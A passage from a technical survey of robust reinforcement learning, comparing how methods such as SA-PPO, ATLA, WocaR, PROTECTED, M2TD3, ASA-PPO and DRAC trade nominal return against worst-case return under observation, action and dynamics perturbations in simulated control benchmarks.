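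SA-PPO's nominal return depends heavily on the weight of its smoothness penalty. The agent in the Hopper row used a weight of 0.03. At a weight of 1, the largest the team tried, the nominal return fell to 1,436, which is 55 percent below PPO's and less than the full ATLA agent earned under attack.

### Why robust training sometimes raises the return

A smoothness penalty can regularize training by steering it away from erratic policies. On Hopper, the standard deviation of return between episodes was 542 for PPO and 2 for SA-PPO, so the smoother SA-PPO agent may have fallen less often.

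An adversary can also improve exploration by pushing the agent into states it would not otherwise visit. ATLA agents often trained with a larger bonus for random actions than PPO agents did, and such a bonus encourages exploration even without an adversary.

The third possibility is a weak baseline. PPO trained for fewer steps than ATLA on three tasks, and the team notes that longer training may slightly raise PPO's nominal return. The LSTM in full ATLA may also account for much of the loss on HalfCheetah, where full ATLA earned 13 percent less than ordinary PPO but 10 percent more than PPO with an LSTM. However, the team tuned PPO with an LSTM less thoroughly than ordinary PPO.

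Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

- If the gain disappears when the ordinary agent gets the same network, training steps and tuning effort, the baseline was weak.
- If the gain disappears when the adversary no longer influences data collection, it came from exploration. Tessler and colleagues ran this test on their action-robust agents.
- If the gain survives both tests, regularization is the likelier cause.

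Mandal and colleagues reduced the effect of chance by comparing matched pairs of agents on a pendulum task in which the motor sometimes reversed the agent's command. Each robust agent shared its initial training with an ordinary one, and both faced the same random events in 100 test episodes. Over ten pairs, returns differed little when the motor reversed 0 or 5 percent of commands. At 25 percent, the edge of the uncertainty set, the robust agents' returns were 125 to 129 points higher on average.

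### When a trade-off is unavoidable

Robustness has an unavoidable price when no policy is best under both the nominal and the worst-case model. Xu and Mannor, in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, study this case by maximizing

$$\lambda J_{\text{nominal}}(\pi)+(1-\lambda)J_{\text{worst}}(\pi),$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. In the first section's example, the fast gait earns 1,000 on dry floors and 100 on ice, and the careful gait earns 700 and 600. If the nominal floor is dry, the careful gait costs 300 in nominal return and gains 500 in the worst case. The fast gait is the better choice only when $\lambda$ is above 0.625.

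A designer may not know which $\lambda$ to use before seeing the tradeoff each value produces. For MDPs with uncertain rewards, Xu and Mannor therefore compute the best policies for all values of $\lambda$ in one pass. Their algorithm first finds the most robust policy, then calculates how far $\lambda$ can rise before a different policy becomes better. It switches to that policy and continues until $\lambda=1$. This works when the reward errors are independent across states and described by linear constraints.

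In one application of the method, an operator decides at each stage whether to replace a machine or keep it running. The machine's running cost is uncertain and rises with wear. The policy with the lowest nominal cost had a nominal cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28, compared with 18.76 and 25.68 for the most robust policy. Full robustness raised the nominal cost by 12 percent and lowered the worst-case cost by 12 percent, and other policies offered a range of compromises in between.

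Uncertain transitions make the problem harder because the best compromise can depend on the past. In Xu and Mannor's example, an agent can reach the same state by two routes. There it can take a certain reward of 5 or gamble on an action worth 8 under the nominal model and 4 in the worst case. The first route leads to this state only if the worst case occurs, so the agent should take the 5. The second route always leads there, so weighting the two cases equally ($\lambda=0.5$) makes the gamble worth 6, and the agent should take it. A policy that depends only on the current state can't make both choices, and tracking the past can make the problem intractable.

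The bound by Yang and colleagues also limits how much robustness reduces the long-run average reward. Under the nominal model, the most robust policy earns at least its worst-case reward, so it loses at most $\sigma H_0$ per step, where $\sigma$ is the radius and $H_0$ is the nominal span. With $\sigma=0.01$ and $H_0=10$, the loss is at most 0.1.

### The price in a linear system

For linear systems, the price can be calculated. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, study the system

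$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t+\delta_t,$$

where $x$ is the deviation from a target, $u=Kx$ is the control, $w$ is random noise and $\delta$ is the adversary's disturbance. The controller minimizes the average of $Qx^2+Ru^2$, and the adversary pays $\gamma^2\delta^2$, so a smaller $\gamma$ means a stronger adversary. With a single state variable, the extra nominal cost of using $K$ instead of the best nominal controller $K_\star$ is

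$$\Sigma(K)\,(R+B^2P_\star)\,(K-K_\star)^2.$$

Here $\Sigma(K)$ is the variance of the deviation under $K$, and $P_\star$ is the solution of the nominal planning equation.

The next table applies their equations to a system where $A$, $B$, $Q$, $R$ and the noise variance all equal 1. The last column gives the highest average cost an adversary can cause per unit of disturbance power when there is no random noise.

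| Controller | $K$ | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best nominal controller | −0.62 | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| Robust, $\gamma^2=8$ | −0.68 | 1.63 | 3.16 |
| Robust, $\gamma^2=4$ | −0.76 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| Most robust, limit as $\gamma^2$ approaches 2 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first gains in robustness sacrifice little ordinary performance. Moving from the nominal controller to $\gamma^2=4$ cuts the worst-case cost by 24 percent and raises the nominal cost by only 3 percent. Moving to the most robust controller cuts the worst-case cost by a further 27 percent, but raises the nominal cost by 20 percent. This is because the extra nominal cost grows roughly with the square of the distance from $K_\star$, so small departures add almost nothing to it.

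For systems with several state variables, Lee and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the extra cost, both of which shrink in proportion to $\gamma^{-4}$ as the adversary weakens. The upper bound is smaller for systems with greater controllability, which measures how easily the control can move the system in every direction. The lower bound is larger when disturbances can move the system more strongly under the nominal controller. If $B$ falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example, each unit of control has half the effect, and full robustness raises the nominal cost by 95 percent instead of 24 percent.

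A policy can have a small gap between its nominal and attacked returns and still perform poorly. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) proves that pruning a policy network, which sets some of its weights to zero, cannot worsen a certified bound on this gap. But pruning can lower the nominal return, so a second theorem includes that loss as a separate term.

### Training time and tuning

Liang and colleagues measured training times for five robust methods on the same type of graphics card.

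| Method | Hopper, steps | Hopper, hours | Ant, steps | Ant, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 2 million | 3.0 | 10 million | 8.9 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 4 million | 3.2 | 10 million | 10.2 |
| ATLA | 5 million | 5.6 | 10 million | 12.8 |
| PA-ATLA | 5 million | 5.2 | 10 million | 12.3 |
| WocaR | 2 million | 2.3 | 7.5 million | 8.7 |

On Hopper, WocaR and ATLA both took a little over an hour per million steps, so WocaR's advantage comes from needing fewer steps. WocaR's search for the worst action took 18 percent of its training time. The comparison omits ordinary PPO, so it does not show the full overhead of robust training. For DQN, robust training with a smoothness penalty took about three times as long as ordinary training.

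Training for fewer steps can make the loss in nominal return much larger. When Liang and colleagues limited ATLA to 2 million steps, its nominal return on HalfCheetah dropped from 6,157 to 4,817, or from 13 to 32 percent below PPO. On Walker, it dropped from 14 to 40 percent below PPO, and on Hopper it hardly changed.

Tuning can take longer than the final training run. For SA-PPO, the ATLA team trained 21 agents at each penalty weight and chose the weight whose median agent was most robust. Trying seven weights would take 147 runs, or 441 hours at the Hopper speed in the table. ATLA also needs settings for the adversary, including two learning rates and a bonus for random behavior.

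### Choosing the budget and mixing objectives

Enlarging the uncertainty set beyond a certain point can add little robustness. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents with several robustness radii. Without robust training, the average return was 0.366 under nominal conditions and 0.037 under a large shift in the dynamics. A radius of 0.2 raised the return under the shift to 0.254, and larger radii added almost nothing. Under nominal conditions, all the robust agents had returns of about 0.33 to 0.35, which is 4 to 10 percent lower than without robust training.

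The best radius varies between tasks. In a pole-balancing task, *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) found that gains leveled off at a radius of about 0.4 to 0.6. It recommends choosing a radius in this range, but a designer should also check the nominal return, because returns under perturbation do not show how much the extra robustness reduces performance in unperturbed conditions.

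Another approach, used in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010), is to define several sets with different levels of confidence. Suppose a planner is 90 percent sure that an action is worth at least 7, and certain only that it is worth at least 0. With the larger set, a standard robust planner values the action at 0, while this method values it at $0.9\times7=6.3$. Like the distributionally robust MDPs in the section on planning, this problem reduces to a standard robust MDP.

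WocaR trains agents on a weighted mix of nominal and worst-case values. Liang and colleagues tested 40 different weights on the worst-case value and found that higher weights raised return under attack but lowered nominal return. In their main experiments, the weight started at zero and rose during training to 0.5 on Ant and 0.8 on the other MuJoCo tasks.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar compromise by limiting the adversary. If attacks must preserve a fraction $c$ of the gap between the nominal and worst-case returns, the agent prefers a safer action when its worst-case gain is more than about $c/(1-c)$ times its nominal loss. The careful gait gains 500 in the worst case and loses 300 nominally, a ratio of about 1.7. The agent would choose it with $c=0.6$, where the threshold is 1.5, but would keep the fast gait with $c=0.7$, where the threshold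 is about 2.3.

### Keeping several policies

All these methods settle on one policy before the agent knows whether it will face an attack. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, instead train a small set of policies and let the agent choose among them during use. Their method, PROTECTED, has two stages:

1. In training, it repeatedly looks for a new policy and an attack under which that policy beats every policy already in the set by as much as possible. It then adds the new policy to the set.
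2. In use, it picks a policy at random at the start of each episode, observes the total reward, and gives more weight to policies that have done well. It does not retrain any network.

The first stage aims to leave out dominated policies, meaning those for which some mixture of the other policies does at least as well under every attack. For example, a gait that earns 800 on dry floors and 300 on ice is unnecessary if choosing between the fast and careful gaits with equal probability earns an average of 850 on dry floors and 350 on ice.

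The next table compares a set of five policies with WocaR. The PPO column comes from the ATLA study. Each attacked return is the lowest of the returns under random noise, robust Sarsa, the older learned adversary and PA-AD.

| Task | PPO, nominal | WocaR, nominal | PROTECTED, nominal | WocaR, attacked | PROTECTED, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,390 | 2,526 |
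| Walker | 4,472 | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

On HalfCheetah, PROTECTED avoided almost all of WocaR's loss in nominal performance and was slightly more robust. Switching between policies cannot explain the Walker result, because it cannot make an agent better than the best policy in its set. At least one of the five policies must have been much better than the PPO agent, which again raises the possibility of a weak baseline.

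The agent also needs time to find the right policy, which took up to 800 episodes in the experiments. This may be acceptable for software but not for a robot that falls each time it chooses badly. With five policies and 800 episodes, the theory only guarantees that the average loss is at most 20 percent of the maximum possible return, compared with always using the best policy in the set. When the attack on Ant switched on and off, PROTECTED still had a higher average return than agents with a single fixed policy.

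Training took about twice as long as it did for PA-ATLA or WocaR. Three policies were enough to beat the older methods under PA-AD, but Liu and colleagues prove that some problems need far more. In one problem with only two states and two actions, a near-optimal set must contain at least $2^H$ policies when episodes last $H$ steps, which is 1,024 policies for ten steps.

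## Whether robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over to another

PROTECTED prepares an agent for several attacks, but only on its observations. A real robot can have a drifting sensor, a weak motor and a heavy load at the same time, and combined faults can do more harm than separate ones. The competition controller, for example, fell only under two kinds of attack at once.

### What the theory predicts

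A false observation has the same effect as a change of policy, as the first section explained, and so does an altered action. Suppose a robot earns 10 for turning left at a junction and 4 for turning right. Its policy is to turn left here and right at a similar junction nearby. The robot may turn right here because a false reading makes it confuse the two junctions, or because a fault reverses its steering. In both cases it earns what some other policy would have earned in the unchanged environment, so its return cannot fall below 4. A change in the dynamics, such as the floor giving way in both corridors, can reduce the return of every policy to 0.

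Sun and colleagues point out that the damage from a given change of policy depends only on the environment. An attacker that has learned which way to push the policy can therefore do so by perturbing either observations or actions. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023), which introduced GRAD, extends PA-AD so that the direction its director picks can become either a false observation or an altered action.

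Defenses do not carry over as easily, because an observation adversary can only make the agent act as it would in a nearby state, while an action adversary does not have this limit. If the robot learns to turn left at both junctions, mistaking one for the other does no harm, but it still loses 6 from the steering fault. A smoothness penalty therefore does not directly protect against wrongly executed actions. Training against small action errors may not help against false readings either. If the network is very sensitive, a tiny reading error can switch a motor from full forward to full reverse, a much larger change than the agent trained for. An agent that avoids places where one wrong move is disastrous should be safer against both kinds of error.

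Some protections conflict. Suppose a robot corrects a fraction $k$ of the tilt it observes at each step, so that

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k(x_t+e_t)+w_t,$$

where $x$ is the true tilt, $e$ is the sensor error and $w$ is the effect of a push. With independent random sensor errors of typically 1 degree, the tilt varies by about 1 degree for $k=1$ but only 0.33 degrees for $k=0.2$. After a push of 5 degrees, the controller with $k=1$ is upright again one step later, while the one with $k=0.2$ still leans by 4 degrees, and by 0.5 degrees after ten steps. The slower controller doesn't even help against a constant sensor error of 1 degree, which makes both robots lean by 1 degree.

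### Action-robust agents under changed physics

*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, which tests agents under altered dynamics. It has six MuJoCo tasks and can vary up to three physical properties at once, such as friction, torso mass and thigh mass. It can also apply external forces, as in RARL.

The team compared five TD3-based methods on five of the tasks, training each for 5 million steps from ten random starts. One was M2TD3, in which an adversary picks the most harmful physical parameters within the allowed ranges. The table gives the lowest return over a grid of parameters, then the average.

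| Task | TD3 | NR-MDP | RARL | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 / 2,600 | −745 / 4,198 | 960 / 4,651 | 20 / 7,501 | 2,323 / 5,577 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 / 2,351 | −819 / 1,389 | −212 / 207 | 2,211 / 6,170 | 2,032 / 4,001 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 6 / 340 | 170 / 276 | 245 / 1,688 | 274 / 1,193 |
| Walker | 114 / 2,965 | 16 / 1,501 | 360 / 2,493 | 1,318 / 4,611 | 2,214 / 4,311 |
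| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 / 100,533 | 48,318 / 92,972 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 71,901 / 109,598 |

The NR-MDP column shows that action robustness transferred poorly. These agents trained with an adversary that mixes its own actions into theirs, and their worst-case return was below ordinary TD3's on all five tasks. Their average return was also lower on every task except Ant. Poor training does not explain the result, because the agents had learned to cope with the interference itself, earning about 3,140 on Hopper and 5,170 on Walker against their own adversaries.

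The size of the physical changes may explain part of this result. Ant's torso could weigh up to nine times its normal mass, and friction on Hopper could drop to a tenth of normal. An adversary that only alters commands can't reproduce such changes. Tessler and colleagues found that the same criterion helped when a robot's mass changed, but they compared it with the weaker DDPG. Some of the differences are also small compared with the spread between training runs, although the worst-case results differ in the same direction on every task.

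RARL had a higher worst-case return than TD3 on all five tasks but a lower average return on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. TD3 would therefore be a better choice than RARL on those three tasks if all the tested conditions were equally likely. Domain randomization had the highest average on every task, and M2TD3 had the highest worst case on all but HalfCheetah. Both were trained on the parameter ranges used in the test, an advantage the TD3 and NR-MDP agents did not have. The suite does not test false observations.

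### Several channels in one benchmark

Robust Gymnasium, the benchmark by Gu and colleagues, covers more kinds of disturbance. It has over 60 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms, dexterous hands and teams of agents. The disturbances can act separately or together, at every step or occasionally, and randomly or adversarially. In one test on Ant, a large language model set how much to distort PPO's observations, which lowered the return more than uniform noise from the same range did.

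The published experiments compare ten methods but do not test each one against every kind of perturbation. The closest test of transfer for ATLA, which trains against false observations, used two robot-arm tasks with altered surroundings. One task changed the distance to a door together with the height of its handle, and the other changed an object's position together with its color. ATLA was less robust than RSC, a version of SAC designed to resist misleading correlations. But the comparison included only robust methods, so it does not show whether ATLA was more robust than an ordinary agent.

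The contrast is clearer for PCRPO, an algorithm that balances reward against a safety cost, because its robustness to two kinds of noise did not carry over to a third. On Walker, it did better with random noise in its actions or in the safety cost it observed than it did without noise. But its reward fell when the noise affected its observations of the robot's state. Gu and colleagues found the same drop for a similar algorithm, CRPO, which had also coped poorly with the other two kinds of noise.

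The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes both libraries as young and not yet widely adopted.

### When a filter does more harm than the attack

*RoAd-RL*, a benchmark from June 2026, perturbs only observations, so it cannot directly measure whether robustness transfers to other kinds of perturbation. It does show what happens when a defense distorts information that the agent needs. For the benchmark, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents to land a spacecraft and to drive on a highway. They tested each of these six agents with every combination of three attacks or no attack and seven filters or no filter, for a total of 192 configurations. Each configuration ran for 600 episodes, spread over five perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05.

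The score summarizes the return over all five budgets. A score of 1 means the agent performs as well as it does without an attack or a filter. The table shows four cases and three of the filters. The first filter averages the last three observations, the second rounds observations to 4 bits, and the third replaces any suspicious observation with the last one that seemed normal.

| Task, agent and attack | No filter | Averaging | Rounding | Detector |
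|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN, FGSM | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.55 | −2.02 |
| Lander, SAC, PGD | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Highway, DQN, PGD | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Highway, SAC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.17 |

Averaging the last three readings recovered part of the SAC lander's lost return, but it cut the SAC driver's score almost in half, although the attack had not lowered it. Delay is a likely reason, because the average is one step out of date when a car's position changes at a constant rate. The controller with $k=0.2$ has a similar weakness, since it also suppresses noise by responding more slowly.

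In the published results, the PPO driver scored 1.000 under every attack and with every filter. This could mean that it hardly used its observations. If so, its apparent robustness would not protect it from a faulty motor or a slippery road.

### Training on false observations and altered actions together

In *Learning to Balance Mixed Adversarial Attacks for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Erdem and Üre (2025) combine observation and action perturbations in one model, the action and state-adversarial MDP (ASA-MDP). A single adversary sees the true state and perturbs both the agent's observations and its actions. The parameter $\kappa$ limits the change to the observation, and $\eta$ limits the change to the action. Setting either to zero removes the corresponding perturbation. The adversary learns only from the agent's reward and has no access to the agent's network.

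Simply letting an adversary alter both observations and actions did not work well, because it tended to rely on one kind of attack. For instance, if altered actions do most of the damage early in training, further training does little to improve the adversary's false observations, and the agent gets little practice against them. The proposed algorithm, ASA-PPO, trains the adversary to divide its effort between the two attacks. The adversary's network has shared layers that feed separate outputs for observations and actions, so it can coordinate the attacks.

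Erdem's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Balancing mixed adversarial perturbations*, develops this work and covers three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, spinning an object with a finger, and running. Agents trained against altered actions were not protected against false observations. The journal article also reports that agents trained against false observations were not protected against altered actions. ASA-PPO agents earned higher returns than the compared methods under attacks on observations, on actions and on both, and coped better with perturbation sizes they had not trained on. They still performed well without an attack.

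Their robustness did not reliably extend to changes in mass or damping. This fits the theory, since altered physics can do more than change the agent's policy. Erdem suggests combining mixed attacks with domain randomization to cover both kinds of perturbation.

The evidence is still limited, because the three tasks are fairly simple and Erdem based each comparison of final returns on 20 test episodes. Training takes a lot of computation, and the designer has to choose two perturbation limits instead of one.

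### Robust returns and safety limits

An agent can also be robust in its return but not in its safety. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, train against two adversaries that can disturb the agent in the same ways but have different goals. One tries to lower the agent's reward, and the other tries to make it break a safety limit, such as a maximum tilt.

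Let $h(x)$ be the margin to the limit in state $x$, so that a negative value means a violation. The method estimates the smallest margin that the agent can guarantee from its current state:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\mu}\min_{t\ge 0}\;h(x_t),$$

where $\mu$ is the safety adversary's policy. The states where this value is at least zero form the robust invariant set. Suppose a car is 11 meters from a wall and normally needs 10 meters to stop, but a disturbance can increase this to 12. The car has not hit anything, yet it is already outside the set. Inside the set, the agent maximizes its worst-case reward using only actions that keep it safe. Outside, it ignores the reward and tries to reduce the violation.

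The team tested the resulting algorithm, dually robust actor-critic (DRAC), on a cart with a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker. A version of RARL with a bonus for staying safe heavily violated the safety limits, even without an adversary. Two safety methods trained without disturbances stayed within the limits in undisturbed tests but not under attack.

A version of DRAC trained only against the safety adversary stayed safe when the other adversary tried to lower its reward. This transfer is easier than transfer between channels because a policy that is safe under every allowed disturbance is safe whatever the adversary's goal, as long as the adversary is limited to those disturbances. Training this way helped its return less than its safety, and full DRAC's return was considerably higher. With no adversary, DRAC also had a higher return than the two ordinary safety methods.

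These results may overstate DRAC's robustness, because both test adversaries came from its own training. DRAC also needs eight networks, not counting the slowly updated copies that stabilize training, whereas SAC needs three. The proof that the underlying method finds the best safe policy applies to exact calculations with finitely many states, not to these networks. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the true state, so a false reading can still lead the agent to break a limit.
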